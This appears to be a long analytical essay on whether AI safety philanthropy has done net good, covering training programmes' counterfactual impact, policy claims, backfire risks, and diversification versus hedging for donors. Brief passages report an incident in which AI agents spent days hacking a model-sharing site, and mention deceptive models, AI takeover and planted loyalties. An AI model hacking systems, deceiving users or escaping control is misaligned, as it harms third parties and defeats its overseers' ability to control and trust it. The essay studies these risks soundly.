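Two smaller studies estimate how many people entered the field because of a training programme. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, followed up 342 people who had taken its AI safety course. When they started, 18 were already working in the field, and by the follow-up 123 were. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had wanted to work on AI safety before the course, and they mostly said it helped them get there sooner. The other 20, about 6% of the 342, had no such plans, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field otherwise.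 An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into research teams, estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became researchers who would not have done so without it, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. Both programmes take less experienced people than MATS does, so these results don't apply directly to MATS, but they suggest that a training programme's true effect is far smaller than its placement rate.

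A programme can also matter through one or two exceptional people. Marius Hobbhahn, a respondent in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, founded Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour. He wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland, who works on a different research agenda at Timaeus, said that something like it would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. If Hobbhahn is right, Apollo alone might justify the first $250,000.

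The claims about policy are bigger and harder to check. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy credits most of the concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. He suggests as examples the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, companies' scaling policies, and export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Open Philanthropy had paid for some of the groundwork, including through a 2019 grant to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises policymakers. But the American government had its own reasons to keep advanced chips from China.

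Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes an older case with better evidence. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. The researchers briefed two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and one researcher stayed behind to help draft a bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" on him and his colleagues, though the senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme before the briefing. Muehlhauser's claims would be much easier to assess if an official who worked on the export controls or the AI institutes gave testimony as specific as Nunn's.

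### Did companies have reasons to do it themselves?

A sceptical reader of *The AI people have been right a lot* argued that anyone trying to build a reliable AI product has a strong incentive to do much of this work. The reader's main examples were interpretability and the research of Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to deceive their users. The reader also doubted that an advocacy group had made much difference to the Australian government's plans for an AI safety institute, because official statements about the institute mostly discussed deepfake pornography and jobs. Nor did the reader see much achievement in bringing AI risk into the mainstream, since films had done that since *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968.

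Companies do pay for some outside safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a fund of over $10 million, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists university projects on cyberattacks and other large-scale harms. But Coefficient Giving committed about 35 times as much to AI safety in 2025 as that fund holds in total. Companies also employ their own safety researchers, who would presumably have worked on many of the same problems once their products needed it.

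The objection is strongest for research that makes a company's product more reliable and weakest for work that might embarrass the company. Coefficient Giving notes that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A company can investigate its own failures, but outsiders have little reason to trust the result.

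### Harms that don't depend on speed

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) lists eight ways that safety work might backfire, including acceleration. Most of the others are possibilities, and there is much less evidence that grants have already caused them than there is for acceleration through OpenAI and Anthropic.

Funders have thought about bad regulation for longer than any other possible harm. By late 2020 Open Philanthropy was asking whether stricter rules in America and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe, or raise it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. It did not know whether such rules would do good or harm, even if it could get them passed. Muehlhauser, who wrote its post on the question, used an example to show how much this matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good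 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units. If there is also a 20% chance that it does 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20, and each unit of good costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. Open Philanthropy often dropped such goals for this reason and paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing.

Campaigning can turn people against the cause. Karnofsky thinks this is a bigger danger in AI than in global health, because nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, while any effort on AI faces a coalition trying to do the exact opposite. He has also heard many stories of people who did good safety work but badly annoyed someone important.

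False reassurance could do more damage than either. Researchers may pursue a method that looks promising instead of one that would have worked, or a company may think the method has solved a problem when it hasn't. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* uses the Paris AI Action conference as an example of institutions making easy, visible gestures towards safety while neglecting catastrophic risks. Schmied's readers added a related danger from computer security, where protective software often has privileged access to everything it protects, which gives attackers a new way in. Software that monitors AI agents could have the same weakness.

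AI systems might also have moral standing, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. Schmied points out that this would make it less valuable to prevent human extinction, since the AI systems that outlived us might have good lives. Research into controlling AI could then also do more harm, because its methods might restrain or hurt beings that can suffer. Even if AI systems can't suffer, treating them as enemies might make them behave like enemies, especially if future models work by imitating people. Nobody knows how likely any of this is, but a donor who takes it seriously can't assume that better control is always good.

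Schmied's remaining worry is that the field will become less honest as it grows and becomes more professional. This harm is hard to measure, but it is the one most directly tied to the size of the budget, and Coefficient's AI commitments have roughly tripled in a year.

### AI takeover and human power grabs

Schmied also lists the possibility that preventing an AI takeover makes a human takeover more likely. This deserves more attention than the rest of the list because it applies to almost every kind of safety work.

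Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control has good reasons to want few companies building it. Two companies can agree to slow down more easily than ten, and a regulator can watch them more closely. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, accepts this argument in an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, but says that a very small group would then hold an extremely powerful technology, which historically has turned out badly for everyone else.

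The opposite policy, spreading powerful AI widely, makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also means more developers who might lose control of a system and more people who might misuse one. Technical research involves a milder form of the same conflict. Research that gets AI to reliably obey its owners makes it less likely to seize power for itself, but also more useful to an owner who wants to seize power.

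Which policy is better depends on how likely each disaster is, and Wiblin has found well-informed people who put the chance of catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a law that concentrates AI development in a few companies would halve the chance of an AI takeover but add 2 percentage points to the chance of a human one. If the chance of an AI takeover is 50%, the law removes 25 points of risk and adds 2. If it is 0.1%, the law removes 0.05 points and adds 2, so it creates 40 times as much risk as it removes. The two risks balance at 4%, or at 8% if a human dictator would be twice as bad as an AI one, perhaps because people are more likely to inflict suffering on purpose.

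So a donor who funds such a law could be doing great good or great harm, and experts who differ only on one probability would disagree about which. Some safety work avoids this problem. Karnofsky has become more interested in security measures that stop anyone from secretly planting loyalties in an AI model, because these protect against both human conspirators and rogue AI. They are also worth having even if only some companies adopt them, because if attackers sabotage seven out of ten companies, the world still has three reliable sources of AI.

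### What people have concluded

Schmied begins with Karnofsky's remark that the odds of doing good in AI safety are "worse than 51/49". Karnofsky said this to Wiblin in July 2025, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin had asked whether someone working on a well-defined safety project could be reasonably confident of doing more good than harm. Karnofsky thought the chance was barely above half, judged by effects over the next several billion years.

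When Wiblin asked about doubling every kind of AI safety work at once, Karnofsky agreed that the odds of doing good would probably be better than 51/49, because random errors tend to cancel out over many projects. He also said that malaria nets would be very close to 50/50 if we judged them by their effects on all future generations. He still thinks AI is probably the most important cause to work on, though he doubts that it beats the others by orders of magnitude.

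Wiblin was more optimistic about a shorter period. He thought that if work on alignment, interpretability and security made any difference, there was about a 60% chance that people looking back in 20 to 50 years would find it had helped. But he thought any particular piece of work was much more likely to make no difference at all.

Schmied also gives 60%, but for the whole of AI safety so far. He calls this a guess he would readily change, and says he has no properly considered view. He wrote the list because he thought people in the field were too confident, which might make them too quick to act.

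A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety and other work meant to benefit future generations, doubted that anyone could be more than about 60% or 70% confident that an action would be robustly good for the long-term future. The grantmaker argued that every project depends on a long chain of assumptions, such as that a senator will support a bill, the bill will pass and it will work as intended. The grantmaker was also unsure whether the movement to benefit future generations had done more good than harm so far, partly because it had probably helped to cause some of the worst acceleration of AI capabilities in the past decade. Another forum member replied that nearly all of that acceleration came from people who chose to work directly on capabilities, and very little from the side effects of safety projects.

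Others are sure that the effect has been bad. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* argues that no safety advance at or before Anthropic was large enough to justify the speed-up in AI development that its researchers caused. The author also thinks nobody can control human-level AI for long enough to be safe, and if so, almost no technical advance would count as a benefit. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects partly that careers listings present OpenAI and Anthropic as places to work on safety, so newcomers may strengthen a race they hoped to prevent.

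Berger counts starting the field among his organisation's biggest successes. Another defender argues that anyone who blames the movement for creating the frontier labs must also credit it for the people who now understand the risks. In this view, AI would have arrived only slightly later without the movement, and the world would have been much less prepared. Counting both effects is fair, but the answer then depends on how much later AI would have arrived.

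### Why the numbers are weak evidence

It would be a mistake to average these figures and conclude that AI safety philanthropy is about 55% likely to have done good, partly because they are estimates of different things. Karnofsky was talking about single projects over billions of years, Wiblin about types of research over a few decades, and Schmied about everything that has happened so far.

Many projects together can be much more likely to do net good than a single project because, as Karnofsky points out, random errors cancel out. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, and the projects are independent. The chance that the total is positive is about 54% for 100 projects, 73% for 1,000 and 98% for 10,000.

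But the calculation fails if one project matters far more than the others. If we add one project to the 1,000 that is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, the chance of a positive total falls from 73% to about 50%. AI safety philanthropy looks more like this case. If the OpenAI grant and the support for Anthropic did harm, they probably did more of it than any other project, and a few hundred good training grants might not make up for one of them. Projects are also not independent, since many rest on the same beliefs about how AI will develop and may all fail together if those beliefs are wrong.

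No one can observe a world in which the donors gave nothing, and Campos and Schiff add that some of the dangers may appear only in the future, so donors get little feedback on what works. Without a comparison, a probability close to 50% is almost impossible to check. A commenter on *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk* noted that it is hard to tell whether such a small advantage is real. To measure a success rate to within one percentage point, researchers would need about 9,600 independent projects with known outcomes. Coefficient made just over 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, and nobody knows what effects any of them will have had in a billion years.

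The people making these judgements also have interests in the outcome. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it through his marriage. Berger is judging his own organisation, and he has disclosed that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. Critics have positions to defend too. None of this makes their arguments wrong, and Karnofsky's doubts are more striking because they apply to his own work. But people with a stake in the answer also decide which facts become public. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, says that Coefficient has done several detailed investigations of the programme's impact and published none of them. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants well enough to name the ten worst.

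### What would change the estimate?

The easiest useful evidence to collect would come from applicants whom training programmes narrowly rejected. Most programmes score applicants, and those just below the cut-off are probably about as able as those just above it. Thomas-Walters proposes checking what share of each group works full-time on AI safety 18 months later, which is often public on LinkedIn. If 60% of those just above the cut-off did so and 45% of those just below it, the programme would have added about 15 people to the field for every 100 it accepted near the cut-off.

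There is some evidence that scores close to the cutoff are a poor guide to ability. A senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that one of the two who turned out strongest had first been rated "below average". Several programmes would have to pool their data, because some take only 12 to 30 people at a time, and they would need past applicants' consent or another proper basis for using it.

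Kidd's main objection to a more rigorous trial is that turning away some of the best applicants at random would waste talent when powerful AI may be only a few years away. That doesn't apply to a study of people MATS has already rejected. He also argues that outsiders may lack the expertise to judge whether research reduces existential risk. This objection is stronger, because a study of which jobs people get can't show whether their work is any good. It also can't show whether an employer would otherwise have hired someone just as capable. Programmes would have to ask employers to find that out, and hardly any do.

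For the largest entries, documents would help more than surveys. The Musk lawsuit revealed how close OpenAI came to running out of money in 2018, which made the effect of the grant easier to estimate. Similar records of what Karnofsky did on the board, or of the investors Anthropic turned down in 2021, could substantially change a reasonable person's estimate. Coefficient could publish its own evaluations at any time.

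Evidence that the grants made little difference would weaken the case that they did harm as well as the case that they did good. As with Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, money that changed little can't have done much harm, so any great harm would have to come from other grants.

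## Does giving to other causes protect against an AI grant that does harm?

A donor who can't tell whether AI safety grants do net good can't insure against harm by putting part of the budget into malaria nets. Insurance pays out when a loss occurs, but nets do no extra good if the AI grants backfire.

### What expected value says

Suppose a donor has $100 million. Each $1 million spent on AI safety has a 55% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 8 units of harm, so on average it does 5.5 − 3.6 = 1.9 units of good. Each $1 million spent on bed nets does 1 unit of good for certain. Suppose, for now, that the AI grants either all do good or all do harm.

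| Share given to AI | Total if AI grants help | Total if they do harm | Average | Chance of a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | −800 | 190 | 45% |
| 50% | 550 | −350 | 145 | 45% |
| 30% | 370 | −170 | 127 | 45% |
| 11.1% (one ninth) | 200 | 0 | 110 | 0% |
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

A donor who maximises expected value gives everything to AI, because the AI grants average 1.9 units and nets average 1. The risk of harm is already included in that 1.9, and without it the grants would average 10. If the chance of doing good fell below 50%, nets would be the better choice, and below about 44% the AI grants would do harm on average. In either case the right share for AI is zero, so the donor has no reason to choose an intermediate share such as 30%.

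A story told on effective altruism forums illustrates a similar point. A driver suspects that she has passed her hotel, so she slows to half speed while she thinks about it. Then she realises that half speed is wrong either way, because she should drive on at full speed if the hotel is ahead and turn round and drive back at full speed if it is behind her. Slowing down does make sense when speed is the problem, such as when a donor is making grants too quickly to check them properly.

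Some donors want to be sure of doing some good, and *Diversify Your Moral Risk Portfolio* describes a conflict between this and doing the most good. One reader thought people in the movement mainly want to be sure that they do more good than harm overall, though the reader would maximise expected good. An even split doesn't ensure this, because it reduces the possible loss from 800 units to 350 but leaves a loss just as likely. To rule out a loss, the donor has to cut AI to a ninth of the budget and give up 80 of the 190 expected units.

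### When the harm could be catastrophic

If a bad AI grant does h times as much harm as the same money does good through nets, the largest share that can go to AI without risking a net loss is 1/(1 + h). In the example h is 8, so the largest share is one ninth. A 30% cap would rule out a net loss only if h were at most about 2.3, and hardly anyone who worries about AI thinks the stakes are that small.

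If the possible harm is 1,000 units per $1 million, the safe share falls to about 0.1%, or $100,000 of the $100 million. If the possible good is still 10 units, the AI grant does great harm on average and should get nothing anyway. But when the possible harm is larger, the possible good usually is too. If the possible good rises to 1,250 units, which keeps the original ratio of good to harm, giving everything to AI produces 23,750 units on average, while giving only the safe share produces about 124.

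For a donor with $2 billion, a 0.1% cap would allow $2 million in AI grants, which is close to a ban. A moderate cap isn't enough for someone who believes AI grants might contribute to a catastrophe and wants other giving to guarantee against a net loss.

A donor would have to give a huge amount to other causes to balance even a small increase in the risk of catastrophe. On the illustrative figures used earlier, balancing the harm from the $30 million OpenAI grant would take about $2.7 billion of bed nets.

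If an AI safety grant raised the risk of a catastrophe, giving to malaria nets as well would not lower that risk. A catastrophe would also kill many of the children the nets had saved, so the nets would do less good in the case where they were meant to make up for the grant's harm.

### Spreading money is not the same as hedging

Diversification spreads money over several bets so that less depends on any one of them. A hedge is a second bet that does well when the first does badly. Giving to malaria nets diversifies a donor's giving, but it doesn't hedge an AI grant, because the nets don't do more good when the grant does harm.

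St Jules (2020), in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, gives an example of grants that do protect against one another's side effects. A charity that helps poor people might harm farmed animals by enabling people to buy more meat, and nobody knows whether it helps or harms wild animals. The donor adds a grant for farmed animals and one for wild animals, each with uncertain side effects of its own. These are the worst plausible results, per unit of money for each single grant and in total for a budget of ten units:

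| Grant | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 100 | −300 | −50 |
| Farmed animals | −10 | 100 | −100 |
| Wild animals | −10 | −10 | 100 |
| 1 unit to poverty, 4 to farmed animals, 5 to wild animals | 10 | 50 | 50 |

Each grant on its own might harm someone, but the mixture benefits all three groups even in the worst case, because the extra grants go to the groups that the poverty grant might harm. For AI, the equivalent would be a grant that restored lost preparation time or made an accelerated system safer.

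A reader pointed out that the method is limited when a donor can add the columns into one total, because a mixture can then be safe in the worst case only if at least one of its grants is safe by itself. In this example, the wild-animal grant has a worst total of 80, so a cautious donor could fund it alone. Similarly, all of the safety in the mixture of AI grants and nets comes from the nets.

St Jules replied that the worst cases for different grants need not happen together. Suppose two grants can each do anything from 1 unit of harm to 2 units of good, but one does well whenever the other does badly, so their total is always 1 unit of good. The pair then can't do net harm, although either grant alone could. He didn't expect real grants to offset each other so exactly, but a pair can avoid net harm without that.

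Suppose that AI safety grants, if they backfire, do so by speeding AI up, and that $1 million spent on slowing AI does 8 units of good if they have backfired and 4 units of harm if they haven't. Spending $1 million on slowing AI then does 3.6 − 2.2 = 1.4 units of good on average. A donor who splits $100 million evenly between safety grants and slowing AI gets 300 units if the safety grants help and breaks even if they do harm, for an average of 165. So a real hedge would let the donor rule out a loss while keeping half the budget in AI safety grants, and would do more good on average than the 110 units available with nets.

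### Can AI grants cancel out one another's mistakes?

In the example so far, the AI grants all succeed or fail together. Suppose instead that the donor makes 100 separate grants of $1 million, and that each turns out well or badly independently of the rest. The expected total is still 190 units, but the total is negative only if 44 or fewer of the grants do good, which has about a 2% chance of happening. Spreading money within AI safety would then cut the risk of a net loss from 45% to about 2%, even if the donor gave nothing to nets.

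Karnofsky's point that random errors cancel out holds for unrelated mistakes, such as one advocate offending a senator and one research group misleading people with a bad result. The risk of speeding up AI development is different, because the same mechanism can affect many grants at once. If AI companies hire most of the good researchers whom safety programmes train, every training grant has the same problem. If fixing visible faults leads companies to release models sooner, much of the work on improving models' behaviour has that effect.

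Suppose there is a 20% chance that safety work speeds AI up so much that every grant does harm. If it doesn't, each grant has about a 69% chance of doing good, independently of the rest. A single grant still has a 55% chance of doing good. But the chance of a net loss across 100 grants is now 20%, and making 10,000 smaller grants wouldn't reduce it.

Even a small correlation between grants' results removes most of the benefit of spreading money across them. If the correlation between any two grants' results is ρ, then n equal grants reduce variation only as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 grants reduce variation about as much as nine independent ones, and 10,000 about as much as ten.

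Spreading money also helps less when a few grants are very large. Coefficient Giving says most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million. The three grants total nearly 30% of a $1 billion budget.

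Coefficient has also changed who approves grants, so a typical one now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. That could let more individual mistakes through, but it may also make the mistakes less alike, since fewer grants pass through the same few senior people.

Spreading money across projects helps most when a grant can fail but can't do harm. Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, observes in *Most donors get risk wrong* that if only 4% of projects are big successes, a donor who backs five has an 82% chance of backing none of them. Backing more projects improves those odds, but if 4% of projects do great harm, it also raises the chance of funding at least one of those, to 87% for a donor who backs 50.

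### Would work to slow AI be a hedge?

Work to slow AI is the most direct hedge against acceleration. If safety research brings powerful AI forward by three days and a campaign for regulation delays it by three days, the world gets the benefits of the research and loses no time to prepare. Research on how to verify a pause could also help. It would be most valuable if AI started moving dangerously fast, and it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down if things go well.

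In a discussion of *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* (2018), its author, Hauke Hillebrandt, suggested that lower taxes on labour and more migration might slow AI, presumably by making it less attractive to replace workers with machines. But a donor would have little hope of measuring the delay or showing that it matched the acceleration from other grants.

Attempts to slow AI can also backfire, through bad laws or a political backlash. The hedge works only to the extent that the two kinds of grant fail for different reasons, so a backlash is a particular problem because it would damage the research grants too.

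A cap on AI's share of the budget makes hedging against a harmful AI grant harder, because work to slow AI is also AI safety philanthropy. A donor who has reached the cap would have to cut research to fund that work, or leave the research unhedged and buy more bed nets.

Some giving outside AI, such as biosecurity grants, acts as a partial hedge. If safety grants speed up AI, and faster AI makes it easier to create a dangerous virus, better defences against pandemics become more valuable. Coefficient Giving increased its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. These defences would do little about an AI system that escaped human control, though. Giving to malaria nets isn't a hedge in this sense, because nets don't protect against any of the harms that faster AI could cause.

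### Investments that pay off if AI moves fast

A donor can also try to hedge with investments, which Roth Tran (2017) calls mission hedging in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* She shows that a foundation that fights lung cancer might do more good by buying extra tobacco shares than by avoiding them, as it normally would. If smoking increases, the shares rise and the foundation has more money when it needs more.

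Suppose $1 million spent on advertising persuades 1% of smokers to quit, and there will be either 10 million smokers or 5 million, with equal probability. A foundation with exactly $1 million in both cases persuades 75,000 people on average. If it instead holds tobacco shares that will be worth $1.5 million in the first case and $500,000 in the second, it still has $1 million on average, but it persuades 150,000 people or 25,000, an average of 87,500.

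This works only if the shares rise when the problem gets worse and an extra dollar then does more good. Hillebrandt thought AI safety was one of the most promising uses of the strategy, but his readers doubted both conditions. AI shares might fall after a scandal that revealed a serious danger, and faster AI progress might make the problem bigger but harder to do anything about. One reader added that many people working on AI safety at the time weren't trying to slow AI down, and that some thought faster progress might help. If it did help, the hedge would pay out at the wrong time.

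In 2022 a researcher made a more detailed case against the strategy, using a model that compared AI shares with a broad mix of investments. The researcher assumed that donors could borrow to invest, and adjusted both options to the same level of risk, about twice that of the world stock market. At that level, a global mix of shares and bonds would return about 12% a year. AI shares are already risky because they are concentrated, so the donor could add little borrowing. The researcher expected them to return about 7% before borrowing, no better than American shares in general. To match the global mix, the hedge would therefore have to return several percentage points more than usual in a world of fast AI progress.

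The researcher also doubted that AI shares would follow AI progress closely. Across industries, the correlation between revenue growth and shareholder returns was only about 0.2. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with scores on AI tests, barely higher than the American stock market's 0.15. The researcher thought that even a carefully chosen basket of shares would probably have a correlation with AI progress of no more than 0.5.

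A company that bakes bread has a much better reason to hedge than an AI safety donor does. If its profit margin is 10% and wheat is its only cost, a 5% rise in the price of wheat wipes out almost half its profit, and wheat contracts protect it almost perfectly. Slightly faster AI progress makes a donor's money only slightly more valuable. The researcher thought there was a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not move more money into this kind of hedge.

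Under the same model, however, donors who can't borrow should probably hedge, because the alternative loses most of its advantage. The researcher also admitted to more or less making up the formula for how much more a dollar is worth when AI moves faster. And someone who thinks the market underestimates AI has an ordinary reason to buy AI shares, unrelated to hedging. Anthropic's early investors did extremely well, but that supports this reason for buying more than it supports hedging.

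Many of the largest AI safety donors now have the opposite problem, because their wealth is already tied to AI companies. Lewars notes that semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026. If AI shares crash, much of the movement's funding will be lost too, and he thinks a donated dollar will be worth most then. A crash might also mean that AI is advancing more slowly, which would make the money less urgent. But donors can't count on this, because interest rates or competition can push share prices down while research continues at full speed.

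Investments that pay off if AI moves fast don't remove doubt about whether a grant does good or harm. An AI safety donor will presumably spend the returns on more AI safety grants, and if those grants speed AI up, they will add to the problem. The hedge helps only if the donor can fund something more likely to do good than the grants that caused the worry. Buying shares could also speed AI up directly, although the effect is probably negligible for small holdings in large public companies.

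### Falling returns limit AI spending without any doubt about harm

Diminishing returns can justify splitting money between worldviews. They also give a donor who maximises expected value a reason to stop adding money to AI at some point, even if no AI grant could do harm. For example, if the first $20 million of AI grants does 10 units of good per $1 million, later grants do less, and nets always do 1 unit, the donor would switch to nets once AI grants did less than 1 unit per $1 million.

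| AI spending | Good per $1 million |
|---|---|
| First $20 million | 10 |
| Second $20 million | 5 |
| Third $20 million | 2 |
| Fourth $20 million | 0.8 |
| Last $20 million | 0.3 |

The donor should give $60 million to AI and $40 million to nets, which produces 380 units in total. Giving everything to AI produces 362. A 30% ceiling on AI giving produces only 320, because it moves $30 million from AI grants that produce at least 2 units per $1 million to nets that produce 1.

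With the 45% chance of harm included again, and harm fixed at 8 units per $1 million, the first $20 million still averages 1.9 units per $1 million, but the second averages 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 8 = −0.85. The donor should therefore stop at $20 million. This holds even if the possible harm shrinks in proportion to the possible good, because the second $20 million then averages 0.95 units, slightly less than nets. Doubt about whether grants help or harm has cut the AI budget by two thirds, but only because it lowers the average value of each further grant. If better evidence reduced the chance of harm to 20%, and harm does shrink in proportion to the good, the donor should go back to spending $60 million.

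It is hard to say how quickly returns to AI safety money fall in practice. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient staff explain that they increasingly look for people to fill gaps where they have had no good applications. This takes far more staff time per dollar than their other ways of making grants. So the next good grant is getting harder to find, although it may be just as valuable as earlier ones.

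Returns also depend on who is giving. Coefficient Giving says it can typically point other donors to AI safety grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones, partly because Good Ventures isn't well placed to support some areas and organisations. A donor who looks only at Good Ventures' marginal grants could therefore underestimate what their own money would do.

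How much good Coefficient's AI grants do also depends on other donors, because a project they have fully funded doesn't need Coefficient's money. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expects its AI safety giving to rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation expects to go from nothing to $250 million. Their combined giving would grow tenfold in a year. Coefficient's next AI dollar will do less good if they fund the projects Coefficient would have chosen, but it may do as much good as before if they mostly fund work that suits AI companies.

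Returns to other causes also fall. Lewars reports that GiveWell has lowered its funding bar from eight times its benchmark to six as more money has become available, so the weakest grants it will accept do a quarter less good per dollar than before. If the return on nets in the example fell by the same proportion, from 1 unit to 0.75, the fourth $20 million of AI grants would become the better choice. A donor with no doubts about harm should then spend $80 million on AI, even though the AI grants themselves had not changed.

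## Which views about risk would justify a ceiling on AI funding?

A donor who maximises expected value may stop funding AI once returns fall, but won't limit it further just because the next grant might do harm. Someone who wants a ceiling for that reason has to reject part of the expected-value approach. They might especially dislike the chance that their own giving does harm, think the evidence doesn't support any single probability, believe that causing harm is worse than failing to help, or distrust their own reasoning. All of these views have serious defenders, but most versions imply that AI should get either everything or very little, not a moderate share such as 30%.

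### Wanting to be sure that one's own giving helped

A donor with *difference-making risk aversion* gives more weight than an expected-value calculation would to the chance that their own donation does harm or achieves nothing. This differs from ordinary caution, which is about how the world turns out.

In the simplest version, a donor counts each unit of net harm as more than one unit of good. The earlier donor has $100 million to split between AI grants and malaria nets. Per $1 million, the AI grants have a 55% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 8 units of harm, while the nets are certain to do 1 unit of good. Suppose the AI grants all succeed or fail together. If the donor counts a unit of net harm as less than 1.22 units of good, they should still give everything to AI. Above 1.22, the right share for AI drops at once to one ninth, the most it can receive without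 risking net harm, and stays there however much more weight the donor gives to harm.

Some donors would also prefer a smaller, more certain gain to a larger, less certain one, even if neither risked a loss. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a donor whose satisfaction rises with the square root of the good they do, so four times the good is only twice as satisfying. Such a donor would put about 2% of their donations into AI. That split does about 120 units of good if the AI grants succeed and 80 if they fail, compared with a certain 100 from nets alone.

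These ceilings depend on the AI grants succeeding or failing together. If the grants are independent, the chance of a net loss is about 2% even with the whole budget in AI, so a donor who cares only about avoiding net harm has almost no reason for a ceiling.

The ceilings also depend on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. If the donor would have left it in the bank, buying nets does 1 unit of good per $1 million. If the donor would have bought nets, buying them makes no difference, while the AI grants make the world either 9 units better or 9 units worse. A donor who counts harm as more than 1.22 times as important as benefit should then give AI nothing instead of a ninth of the money. It is hard to see why the choice of comparison, which is a matter of bookkeeping, should change the ceiling so much.

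The main objection is that donors who protect their own records can make the world worse. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can either save two lives for certain, with a side effect equivalent to losing a tenth of a life, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that if both donors take them, exactly one succeeds, and together they save four lives for certain. If both choose the safe option, they save the equivalent of only 3.8. But a sufficiently cautious donor won't gamble, because their own gamble might save nobody.

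A single donor can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a village has a good year, worth 10 units, or a bad one, worth nothing. One grant adds 10 units either way, so the village ends up with 20 or 10. Another adds nothing in a good year and 21 units in a bad one, leaving the village with 10 or 21. The second grant is better for the village, because both give it a 50% chance of 10 units, but the second gives it a 50% chance of 21 instead of 20. The square-root donor still prefers the first, because the second has a 50% chance of making no difference.

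The same point applies to AI grants. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a grant has a 55% chance of lowering it by 0.010 percentage points and a 45% chance of raising it by 0.008. Taking both possibilities into account, the grant lowers the chance of catastrophe to 9.9981%, though the donor may never learn whether it helped. A donor who is cautious about how the world turns out, rather than about whether their own grant does harm, would prefer making the grant to doing nothing. They might also prefer it to bed nets more strongly than a risk-neutral donor does, because they give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. Greaves and colleagues think this kind of caution may well strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes, though they say it can also weaken it.

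They argue that difference-making risk aversion isn't pure benevolence, and suspect that it often reflects a wish for one's own life to be meaningful, but they don't say it is wrong. That wish is understandable in someone giving away their savings, but it is a poor basis for the policy of a foundation that exists to help other people.

The story of Rio and Renzo is less of a problem for Coefficient Giving than for small donors. Two donors who worried about their combined record would both gamble, and Coefficient supplies so much of the field's money that its record and the field's largely overlap. But the village example involves only one donor, so it applies to donors of any size.

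### When the evidence supports no single probability

A donor with *imprecise credences* uses a range of probabilities because the evidence doesn't support a single number. Suppose the chance that the AI grants help could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The grants' average value per $1 million then ranges from 0.35 × 10 − 0.65 × 8 = −1.7 units to 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 8 = +3.7 units, while the value of nets is still 1 unit.

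One way to choose is the *maximality rule*, under which a donor rejects an option only if some other option is at least as good at every probability in the range and better at one or more. This rules out wasting the money, because nets are always better. But it allows any split between AI and nets, including giving everything to one of them, because AI is better than nets if its chance of helping is above 50% and worse below that.

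In *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, St Jules prefers a stricter test, which accepts a mixture of grants only if its average is better than doing nothing at every plausible probability. If AI's share is s, the lowest average is (1 − s) − 1.7s, or 1 − 2.7s, which is at least zero only if s is at most about 37%. Under this test, doubt about whether AI grants help or harm does lead to a moderate ceiling.

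The ceiling depends on the bottom of the range. The top doesn't affect it at all.

| Lowest plausible chance that the AI grants help | Largest AI share that passes the test |
|---|---|
| 45% | 100% |
| 40% | 56% |
| 35% | 37% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 0% | 11% |

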